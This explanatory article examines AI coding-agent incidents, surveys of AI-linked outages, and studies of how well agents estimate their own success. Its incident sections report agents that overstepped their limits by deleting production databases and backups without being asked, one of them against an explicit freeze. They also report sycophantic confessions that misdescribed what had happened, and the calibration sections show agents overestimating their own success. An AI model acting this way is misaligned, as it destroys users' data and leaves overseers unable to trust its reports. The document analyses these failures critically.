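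The visible backups disappeared too. AWS support found a hidden one and restored it within 24 hours, and the recovered table of course answers had all 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that better support now adds 10% to the bill. A human approved the destructive command, so an approval step alone is not a reliable barrier. In an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev takes responsibility and argues for limiting what an agent can reach rather than trying to block every dangerous command.

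The evidence about Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, is much thinner. The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, which caused a 13-hour interruption. The newspaper's account came from four unnamed people, and AWS never released its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service, a cost-tracking tool, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

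These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, and all of them can be true. The newspaper's sources describe what the agent did, while Amazon describes the permission that allowed it. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* summarizes reporting that Kiro normally needs approval from two people but had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Amazon argues that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, which is plausible but doesn't explain why the agent deleted an environment. Without the internal report, nobody outside Amazon can say whether the agent gave a warning.

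### A confident guess or an unchecked call

Commentators have attributed these incidents either to a model that made a confident guess and acted on it, or to a badly protected system that let one unchecked call destroy everything. A useful test is to change either the model's behavior or the system's protections and hold the other fixed.

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer tried to remove one of two conflicting volumes with the same API call and mistakenly deleted the one that held production data. The customer's first-person post, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, mentions no agent but does not rule one out. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* that the call deletes immediately and permanently. So an ordinary mix-up could cause the same kind of loss, and someone at Railway knew about the gap between the API and the dashboard. With the 48-hour delay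 in place, the same mistake by the same agent would have caused only a brief interruption, so the second reading explains the size of the damage well.

It does not explain why the agent made the call. Nobody had asked for a deletion, as Abdelwahab agrees, and the agent had to search for a key before it could delete anything. A more cautious agent would have asked first, and the incident would not have happened despite PocketOS's weak protections. The first reading is right to that extent, but the evidence doesn't show that the agent was "confident". No one asked it beforehand how likely its assumption was to be true, and an agent can act on an assumption it would have put at 60%. Even the claim that it guessed comes from its own later explanation.

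The Replit incident supports the first reading more strongly than the DataTalks.Club incident does. The Replit agent acted against an explicit freeze, while the DataTalks.Club owner had asked for a deletion and approved the command. Agents commonly violate constraints in ordinary sessions, and the Replit incident is a serious case of this.

The system reading is better supported overall, mainly because outsiders can check it. Railway confirmed the token's reach and the missing delay, and Replit confirmed that its agent could reach production. This reading also leads to fixes that work regardless of the agent's reasoning. The speakers' motives also matter when weighing these statements. Crane had contacted lawyers and blamed the suppliers. Cooper, in a statement to ABC News, blamed a "rogue customer AI", and Amazon blamed the user of a tool it makes. Admissions that go against the speaker's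 own interests, such as Railway's about its API and Grigorev's about relying too much on the agent, deserve more weight.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its action. It replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive action without being asked, and had not read Railway's documentation. This reply was treated as a confession in many headlines. Such replies are common. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent apologized after deleting 48,000 files. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports a similar admission from Claude Opus 5, which had mistaken production for a test environment. In that case, backups saved only part of the data.

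A language model writes its explanation after the event from the text in front of it, whereas a person who confesses may remember deciding. That text includes the commands it ran, the bad result and an angry question, from which the model can write a believable story of carelessness whether or not carelessness was the cause. Live Science adds that agents can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to give users the answer they seem to want. The way a user questions an agent can also encourage such an answer. According to Tom's Hardware, the Replit agent said that it had "panicked" only "when pushed", and Lemkin also asked it to score the severity of its actions out of 100.

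Both confessions contain statements that outsiders can check, and neither is fully accurate. The Replit agent admitted to destroying all the production data and said that no version survived, but the rollback worked. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, but the system rule it quoted forbids destructive "git commands", meaning commands to the tool that stores versions of code, and the deletion was not a git command. The agent argued that deleting a volume was worse. That is a fair criticism of the act, but it doesn't mean the deletion broke the quoted rule.

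An agent's confession is still useful because it gives investigators claims to check. If the agent says it never checked which environment the volume belonged to, an investigator can search the record of the run for such a check. If it says it assumed the deletion would affect only staging, that assumption may appear in notes it wrote before the deletion call. Those notes are better evidence than the confession because the outcome could not have shaped them.

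An investigator can test a possible cause by restoring a test copy to the moment before the deletion and letting the agent continue many times, changing one thing at a time. If the agent stops deleting the volume once it reads that production shares the storage, a false belief about staging probably mattered. If it deletes the volume anyway, the reason it gave in its confession was wrong. None of the four companies has published such an experiment.

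### What incident collections can show

The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of such cases, lists PocketOS as *Incident 1469*, with the correct date and a note that Railway helped recover the data. The entry relies on three press reports, but all of them trace back to Crane's post, so none is an independent account. An automatic classifier also labeled "AI" as the entity mainly responsible. A researcher who counted such labels would find support for the explanation that blames the model, even though no one had tested it.

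The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from the news. The AI-generated summary in its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage but omits the recovery. The 30-hour figure appears to come from Crane's post, where it is the time between the deletion and the writing of the post. By then PocketOS was already running again on old data, and the missing records were recovered later. Early reports of permanent loss also proved wrong for Replit and DataTalks.Club, so it is worth looking for follow-up reports before recording the damage listed in a collection like this.

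Collections of incident accounts are useful for showing that a kind of failure can happen and how. They can also reveal that the same safeguard was missing in many cases. In the four incidents here, the agent had more access than its job required. But people are more likely to publish accounts of dramatic losses than small ones, and when an agent's warning prevents a deletion, there is no incident to report.

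The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has counted 698 cases of AI misbehavior. To interpret that number, a reader needs to know what qualified as a case, where the reports came from, and whether several reports of one event were counted as one case. Even with a perfect list, calculating a rate would require the total number of runs. The rate would be about 0.07% if the cases came from a million runs, and 0.0007% if they came from 100 million. If only one case in a hundred becomes public, both figures are a hundred times too low. A rising count is also hard to interpret, since it may reflect more runs, more reporting or more failures per run.

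## Reading surveys and defect counts for AI-written code

Company surveys report percentages, so they seem to offer the failure rate that published incidents can't. In July and August 2026, 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies answered a survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of the leaders had seen a production incident or service outage "linked to" their organization's use of AI coding tools in the previous six months.

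The respondents all worked on mission-critical software with complex code, so the figure doesn't describe software companies in general. A "yes" could also mean one brief incident or fifty long outages, and "linked to" doesn't require AI to have caused any of them. The claim in the headline of Stokel-Walker's article, that AI code causes outages, is stronger than the one the leaders agreed to.

### From a share of firms to a chance per change

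The 81% is the share of firms that had at least one incident in six months, not the share of AI-assisted changes that caused one. If every AI-assisted change has the same chance *p* of causing an incident, and a firm ships *n* of them in six months, the chance that none causes an incident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.81 and solving for *p* gives very different answers depending on how many changes a firm ships.

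| AI-assisted changes in six months | Chance per change that produces 81% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.65% |
| 1,000 | 0.17% |
| 6,000 | 0.028% |
| 50,000 | 0.0033% |

A company that ships 6,000 changes in six months ships about 230 a week, which is plausible for a large one. The chance per change in the top row is about 500 times the chance in the bottom row, and both fit the survey equally well. The average number of incidents per firm is between 1.6 and 1.7 in every row. Without *n*, a developer can't use the survey to work out how risky the next change is.

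The figure can also rise while the tools improve. Suppose each AI-assisted change has a 0.028% chance of causing an incident, and each firm ships 6,000 such changes. If that chance halves but each firm ships 24,000 changes, the share of firms with at least one incident rises from 81% to 96%.

The formula assumes that changes fail independently and that all firms are alike. Both assumptions are false, and both make the estimate of *p* too low. For example, if half the firms average 1 incident and the other half average 4.4, the share with at least one is still 81%, but the overall average is 2.7 incidents per firm. With 6,000 changes each, that is 0.045% per change instead of 0.028%. Incidents that come in clusters have the same effect. But the true figure is lower if leaders were too quick to link incidents to AI.

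The survey result also has no baseline for human-written code. Large companies had production incidents long before they had coding agents, and if they were asked about incidents linked to human-written code, the figure would probably be very high too.

### The 93% who reported a wrong diagnosis

In the same survey, 93% of respondents said that an AI hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact) had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's root cause. This finding concerns AI used for debugging, and a person may have written the code that failed. Respondents could answer "yes" after a single wrong diagnosis, whether a developer corrected it in a minute or it prolonged an outage by a day.

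Wrong diagnoses do occur in ordinary coding sessions, but this question is also the closest one to what Undo, the survey's sponsor, sells. InfoQ describes the company as focused on AI-powered root-cause analysis, and a high figure suggests that existing AI tools need help with that. The sponsor's interest doesn't make the answers false, but it is a reason to look at which questions the sponsor chose, and to ask for the number of wrong diagnoses per hundred attempts before treating 93% as a measure of reliability.

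In another Undo result, more than nine in ten leaders had encountered serious defects, poorly optimized code or "test escapes" (faults that tests missed) in production. The figure combines these problems, so it would include a leader who had seen only slow code.

### Other surveys with similar answers

Two other companies got similar results. New Relic, which sells software that monitors live systems, surveyed 200 US technology decision-makers. *AI code praised in review, but faults rise in production* (Tarre, 2026) describes the sample and the answers. Qodo, which sells code-review tools, commissioned a survey of 500 US engineers and engineering leaders in March 2026 and published it as *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*.

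| Sponsor | Who answered | What they reported | Sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | 300 leaders, US and UK | 81%: an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in six months | Debugging |
| New Relic | 200 managers and executives, US | 82%: a production failure linked to AI-generated code in six months | Monitoring |
| Qodo | 500 engineers and leaders, US | 89%: at least one AI-related production incident | Code review |

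Sampling error alone would be about 4 percentage points either way for Undo and 5 for New Relic, so the difference between 81% and 82% is not meaningful. The agreement between the surveys is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three sponsors surveyed people at larger companies, and New Relic's respondents all worked at firms that already used AI agents in software engineering. All three sponsors also asked whether something had happened at least once, and at busy firms that kind of question produces a high figure across a wide range of failure rates.

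The percentages also change meaning as people repeat them. In New Relic's survey, 78% of respondents reported more incidents after AI-generated code went live. The company's own page, *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), uses the heading "78% more incidents", which implies that the number of incidents rose by 78%. If 78% of firms went from ten incidents to eleven and the rest stayed at ten, incidents would have risen by about 8%. Qodo's title refers to 89% of engineering teams, while its text refers to 89% of organizations. An organization with fifty teams would count toward the 89% of organizations even if only one of its teams had an incident.

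The 82% may be less precise than it looks. Tarre reports that 19% of New Relic's respondents had faced no "challenges" with AI-generated code in the same six months. The two figures add up to about 100%, so they may come from a single question that listed several kinds of trouble.

Some survey figures look like rates but are managers' estimates of other people's work. Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026), based on answers from 200 operations leaders, puts the share of AI-generated code that needs manual debugging in production at 43%. Undo's respondents estimated that 35% of it reaches production before the team fully understands it, and that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code.

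A trial by the research group METR is a reason to be careful with such estimates. In early 2025, experienced developers working on code they knew well took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them faster, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. Later METR estimates could not reliably establish the current effect on speed, so the 19% figure is out of date. But developers and their managers can probably still be wrong about whether AI speeds up the work or slows it down.

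Google's DORA team, which studies how organizations deliver software, surveyed a larger sample of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. DORA linked AI adoption to higher throughput and to greater instability. Google sells AI coding tools, so it had little reason to want the instability finding, which makes that finding more credible than a similar one from a debugging company. The finding is still a correlation between survey answers, and teams that use more AI may also be building newer products or working under more pressure. Lightrun reports the result as "code instability is up almost 10%", which sounds like a measured change over time.

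### Records instead of opinions

Faros AI sells a platform that collects data from companies' engineering systems, so its report, *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), could use records rather than survey respondents' memories. The report analyzes two years of data on 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI adoption with its two quarters of highest adoption, and includes a result only if at least six companies supplied the data and the correlation with AI use was statistically significant.

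| Measure | Change from low to high adoption |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Pull requests merged without review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

The last row is the one people quote. Faros AI takes it to mean that the probability of an incident per merged pull request has more than tripled. Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026) points out that this doesn't follow, because the measure is all incidents divided by all pull requests, with no incident traced to a particular change. An outage at a cloud supplier would raise it as much as an incident caused by bad code.

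The two incident figures are also hard to reconcile. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, but developers merged 16.2% more. The two figures may come from different teams, or a few teams with extreme changes may dominate one of the averages. Faros AI writes that "incidents have tripled", which fits only the figure for incidents per pull request. The 57.9% rise is safer to quote.

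Whether the bug rate rose or fell depends on whether it is measured per pull request or per changed line. Bugs per pull request rose by 28.7%, but the average pull request grew by 51.3%, which suggests that bugs per changed line fell by about 15%. This estimate is rough, because averages of percentage changes don't divide exactly. A fall also wouldn't necessarily make customers better off, because they experience the total number of bugs, and AI may use more lines to do the same job. Faros AI says that it has yet to examine whether the increases persist after allowing for the size of pull requests.

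Comparing each team with itself removes fixed differences between companies, but not the effects of other changes during the two years, such as staff turnover, a growing product or stricter incident reporting. Less than 1% of the pull requests came from agents that started work on their own, so the results mostly describe developers who use AI tools.

Faros AI and DORA disagree about whether good engineering protects a team. DORA concluded that AI amplifies existing strengths and weaknesses. Faros AI found the same deterioration in organizations with and without strong practices, and argues that surveys lag behind events. Records are better evidence than surveys of how many incidents occurred. But neither Faros AI nor DORA assigned teams to use AI, so neither can show that AI caused the results it reported.

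### Comparing AI-written and human-written changes

A more direct approach is to compare AI-written changes with human-written ones. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found an average of 10.83 issues in the AI-generated ones and 6.45 in the human ones. An issue here is something a review finds in a proposed change. It may be a matter of style, and the developer may fix it before merging, so these counts can't show how often either kind of code fails in production.

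Tracking changes after they merge would be better, but the comparison can still mislead if AI and people do different tasks. Suppose 0.1% of documentation changes and 2% of bug fixes cause an incident, whoever writes them. If 80% of AI's changes are documentation and 20% are bug fixes, and the proportions are reversed for people, the incident rate is 0.48% for AI and 1.62% for people. AI looks more than three times safer, although it is just as risky on each kind of task. If developers gave agents the harder jobs instead, AI would look riskier than it is.

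None of these surveys and counts isolates the effect of AI on production failures. A study could do so by randomly assigning comparable tasks to be done with or without AI, then following the merged changes for several months. If the chance of an incident is 0.028% per change, each group would need about 84,000 changes for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual significance level. Reverts, where a team undoes a change, are probably more common. If 5% of changes are reverted, about 430 changes in each group would be enough to detect a doubling. Reverts are an imperfect substitute for incidents, though, since a team may undo a change that worked.

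### Who decides that an outage was "linked to AI"

Survey respondents decide, usually from memory, whether to attribute a failure to AI-written code. After a public outage, the company makes that judgment, and it may be the only party with the evidence.

On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and other services failed for many customers. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, going by the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. On November 13 Microsoft called it "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. Microsoft said this before finishing its review, and promised a full report once the review was complete.

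In July, Microsoft had updated the gateway servers through which customers reach Outlook, and the update contained a defect that could exhaust a server's processor and memory under heavy load. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update passed load testing because the tests focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the defect did more harm on newer ones. *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the simulated traffic in Microsoft's labs didn't match real conditions either. The update then ran for more than three months without trouble.

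In November, Teams traffic moved to the same servers while part of their capacity was out of service. When one server failed, its traffic moved to the next and overloaded that one too, until more than 80% were unresponsive. Microsoft (2026) confirmed in its final report of November 20 that a latent Windows defect was the cause. The defect was months old, so engineers could not fix the problem by rolling back the latest release. In the final report, Microsoft attributed the missing capacity to planned maintenance, but in its preliminary account it had blamed an unrelated issue, so a company's own explanation can change within a week.

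Microsoft's denial could mean that no AI agent took part in the events of November 12, or that no AI tool helped write the July update. Investigators can check the first claim in that day's logs, but they would need the code's history to check the second. The November 13 statement doesn't identify who or what wrote the update. Microsoft sells AI coding tools and has an interest in the answer, but nothing in the published explanation suggests that AI was involved. If the denial is right in both senses, the outage shows that an update written without AI can pass its tests, run for months without apparent problems, and then fail without warning.

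Amazon's outages in March 2026 raise the same problem of wording. The Financial Times linked them to AI-assisted changes, and Amazon replied that none resulted from AI-written code, according to Woodruff. Both claims can be true, because an engineer who follows bad advice from an AI tool but types the command themselves has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code.

AI can also contribute to an outage without writing any code. AI tools now find security flaws faster and more cheaply, so companies have to issue more emergency patches. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, and that experts consider this patching a major cause of some recent outages. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also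 traces some system failures to patches for flaws that AI found. A manager whose service went down after such a patch could honestly answer either yes or no to a survey question about AI-related incidents.

The more code AI writes, the less a link between an incident and AI-written code means. In New Relic's survey, 67% of leaders said that AI generates or substantially rewrites between 51% and 75% of their weekly code. If AI wrote 60% of a firm's code, and that code is as reliable as the rest, each incident has a 60% chance of involving an AI-written line. A firm with two incidents in six months then has an 84% chance (1 − 0.4²) of at least one that involves AI-written code. That is slightly above the figures from Undo and New Relic, even though this example assumes no difference in quality.

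A company can better measure the risk of AI-written code from its own records. For each incident, it finds the change that introduced the fault, even if that change is months old, and records separately whether AI wrote the faulty lines, whether an agent ran the command that triggered the failure, and whether the team was patching a flaw that AI had found. It also needs to know whether AI wrote the changes that caused no incident. If AI wrote 60% of all changes and 60% of those that caused incidents, its share of incidents is no reason to think its code is riskier. If the second figure is 85% instead, the next step is to compare changes of the same size and kind.

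## Asking an agent how likely it is to succeed

Developers usually want to know whether their next change will work, but company records only describe changes that have already shipped. The easiest way to get an estimate is to ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues tested how reliable these estimates are, using GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

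The researchers drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro. The average solution changes 107 lines in about four files, and a run can take 15 minutes. Each model attempted the tasks, and the researchers used the benchmark's tests to check whether its patch worked. Another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read files and search the project's history, but not change or run anything.

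The agent estimated its chance of success at one of three stages. Before the work, it had only the task and the code. During the work, it read the record of the run so far. After the work, it reviewed the finished patch, with instructions either simply to judge whether the patch was correct or to look for bugs before judging.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
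| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average is at least 20 points too high. The errors are also mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

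The AUROC values range from 0.51 to 0.64, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 tasks are too few to estimate them precisely. Claude's AUROC before starting work is 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.78. After a bug hunt it is also 0.64, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.76, the only one the paper reports that is entirely above 0.5.

For all three models, the estimate made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than the ordinary review did, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. The failed qutebrowser patch, whose estimate nearly doubled on review, fits that explanation. But none of the differences is statistically significant, and three independent comparisons would all favor the same side by chance one time in four.

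### Confidence during the work

The agents' estimates fell in successful runs as well as failed ones, so a drop was a poor signal for a developer to stop a run early. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, the average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. The averages for successes and failures stayed within about 5 points of each other, and Claude's estimates fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points). Only Gemini's estimates became better at ranking successes above failures as the runs went on, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

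An earlier experiment found confidence moving the other way. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which is easier than SWE-bench Pro. After every tool call, they asked the model how likely it was to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' ranking of tasks by likelihood of success improved in the early steps, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve. Later their confidence also rose on tasks they would fail, and the ranking ended up worse than at the start.

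Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent read the record. The separate agent's prompt told it to consider signs of confusion, and a longer record probably contains more of them whether or not the run succeeds. This is only a likely explanation, because the models and tasks differed too. A fall in confidence would not have been a reliable signal to stop in either experiment.

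### Calibration error and the Brier score

Subtracting the success rate from the average estimate gives a simple measure of overconfidence, but estimates that are too high on some tasks and too low on others can cancel out. Researchers therefore also report the expected calibration error. They sort the estimates into bands, such as 70–79%, and find the gap between the average estimate and the actual success rate in each band. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands that contain more tasks:

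calibration error = Σ (tasks in band ÷ all tasks) × |average estimate in band − success rate in band|

The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's estimated chance of success on a task and *y* is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A perfect score is 0, and an agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The online shop's three invented agents, which each completed six of ten repairs, show how the measures differ.

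| Agent | Estimates | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for every repair | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 95% for successes, 90% for failures | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| C | 80% for five repairs (four worked), 40% for five (two worked) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Calibration error can't distinguish A from C, although only C's estimates help the shop choose which repairs to check. The Brier score does, because it rewards both calibration and discrimination. It still ranks B last because B was 90% confident in four repairs that failed. Calibration error also depends on where the bands lie. A boundary between 90% and 95% would raise B's error from 0.33 to 0.39.

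An agent's Brier score is easiest to interpret next to *b*(1 − *b*), the score for always quoting the base rate *b*. This baseline is 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. In the same order, the agents scored 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36 after ordinary review, and 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 after a bug hunt. A developer would have made better forecasts in every case by ignoring the estimates and quoting the model's past success rate.

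### Why rescaling leaves the ranking unchanged

A team with a record of estimates and results can correct inflated estimates. One common method, Platt scaling, puts each raw score *s* through an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *c*)), with *a* and *c* chosen to fit the known results. As long as *a* is positive, a higher raw score gives a higher corrected score. The patches therefore stay in the same order, and AUROC, which depends only on that order, doesn't change. Any cut-off on the corrected scores accepts the same patches as some cut-off on the raw scores.

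The usefulness of the corrected scores depends on how well the original scores ranked successes above failures. For agent B, a steep curve could turn 95% into nearly 100% and 90% into nearly zero. GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews barely separated good patches from bad, so the best-fitting curve must be almost flat and give most patches a score near 35%. Rescaling could therefore remove almost all of its 0.42 calibration error without making bad patches any easier to find.

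Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) found the same limit in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, where they measured confidence differently, using the probabilities that four small open models assigned to each piece of code while writing it. After rescaling, the scores were much closer to actual success rates but predicted success little better than the overall pass rate alone.

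A correction also goes out of date. If a team fits the curve on tasks where the agent succeeds 35% of the time and then moves to tasks where it succeeds 70% of the time, the corrected scores may be about 35 points too low.

### Why bug-hunting helped some models more than others

Telling the reviewer to find bugs lowered all three models' estimates. When most patches fail, lower estimates are usually better calibrated even if the reviewer found no bugs, so Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for good and bad patches.

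| | Average fall on patches that worked | Average fall on patches that failed | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |

GPT lowered all its estimates, which had much the same effect as subtracting 11 or 12 points from each. Rescaling made this correction better and without a second review. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, which suggests that the search found real faults. With so few tasks, chance could still explain the difference (*p* = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

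The bug hunt cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review, because the reviewer took almost twice as many steps.

### What a cut-off would let through

Teams that use confidence scores usually set a cut-off, so that high-scoring patches go ahead and a person checks the rest. In the experiment, a 70% cut-off would have let through 72% of the failing patches under ordinary review and 45% under bug-hunting review.

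Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, 65 of them wrong, and the team accepts every patch that scores at least 70%. With ordinary review, the team would accept about 47 wrong patches (72% of 65). With bug-hunting review, it would accept about 29 (45% of 65). The failure rate in this example is GPT's, but the 72% and 45% are for all three models together, so the example doesn't predict the result for any one model.

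The team also needs to know how many of the 35 good patches clear the cut-off, which the paper does not report. Even if all 35 did, 47 of the 82 accepted patches (57%) would be wrong under ordinary review and 29 of 64 (45%) under bug-hunting review, compared with 65% if the team accepted every patch.

When GPT hunted for bugs, its scores fell by a similar amount on good and bad patches. An ordinary review with a higher cut-off, about 82%, should therefore hold back about as many of each as the bug hunt, for less than half the price.

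The cut-off for skipping human review depends on the costs of a review and a bad release. Skipping the review saves money on average only if the chance of failure is lower than the cost of the review divided by the cost of a bad release. If a review costs $50 and a bad release costs $1,000, the chance of failure must be below 5%, so the team needs an accurate estimate of success above 95%. This assumes that the reviewer catches every fault. If reviewers miss some, the cut-off should be somewhat lower.

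None of the three models' estimates could have supported a 95% cut-off for skipping review on these tasks. When Gemini's estimate was close to 100%, the patch worked only about 20% of the time. GPT's corrected scores would be accurate on average, but probably none would come near 95%, so a person would still have to review every patch.

Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those. After a bug hunt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. A reviewer from another company isn't always stricter. In a smaller test of 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%.

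### Newer models

A strong model released later was less overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to estimate their chances of completing command-line tasks from the task description alone. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark, where it completed 73% of tasks, and by 15 points on a harder one, where it completed 62%. Two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

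Part of the improvement comes from agents completing more tasks, not from judging their chances better. An agent that always answers 86% is 51 points too high if it completes 35% of tasks, but only 13 points too high if it completes 73%. GLM-5.2's Brier score on the first benchmark was 0.21, where lower is better. It would have scored about 0.20 by always answering 73%, its actual success rate.

The same estimate can be more reliable from one model than from another. On a task involving authentication over a network connection, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

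Models are again very overconfident when the work is much harder. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its average estimate for the 87 valid problems was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). This selection probably widened the gap, because choosing problems with high estimates favors those where the model most overestimated its chances.

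The model's ratings were more useful for ranking the problems. The AUROC was 0.71, though with only nine successes the 95% interval is roughly 0.52 to 0.91 by a standard approximation. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done well to start with the highest-rated ones, but would have been badly misled by treating the ratings as probabilities.

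Some newer agents can predict their own results closely on average. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) gave agents scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, and asked them what score they expected. The paper reports the prediction error as a percentage of the gap between the score of the model working alone and that of a published specialist model. On average, Claude Sonnet 5's predictions were too low by 1.6% of that gap, and those of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B were too high by 9.2%. The agents predicted a score rather than their chance of success, and an average error near zero can hide large errors in both directions. Still, the result shows that not all agents are overconfident.

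### Other kinds of work

How well an agent's confidence separates successful runs from failed ones varies a lot between tasks, even for the same model. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had five models state their confidence at every step of shopping, household and website tasks, all in simulated environments. All five were overconfident. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.1's confidence at the last step had an AUROC of 0.86 for shopping and 0.85 for household tasks, much better than anything in the SWE-bench Pro experiment. On copies of real websites it was 0.42, worse than guessing. Another prompt, which kept the agent's earlier confidence statements visible, raised the website figure to 0.71. A team therefore can't assume that an AUROC measured on one kind of task, or even with one prompt, will hold for another.

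An agent's confidence may also rank runs well simply because it tracks their length. In the household tasks, failed runs took longer. When Matsnev replaced GPT-5.1's confidence with 1 divided by the number of steps, the AUROC with the plain prompt was 0.96, compared with 0.91 for the best way of combining the stated confidences. Before relying on an agent's estimates, a team should check whether they predict failure better than run length does.

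Agents sometimes hedge rather than overestimate. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent reviewed a data analysis and estimated how many of 100 reasonable repeats would give a more positive answer. Most of its estimates fell between 30 and 70, which was about as unhelpful as constant optimism. Where the data contained a real effect, the estimates correlated only moderately with the results of actual repeats (0.34, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly).

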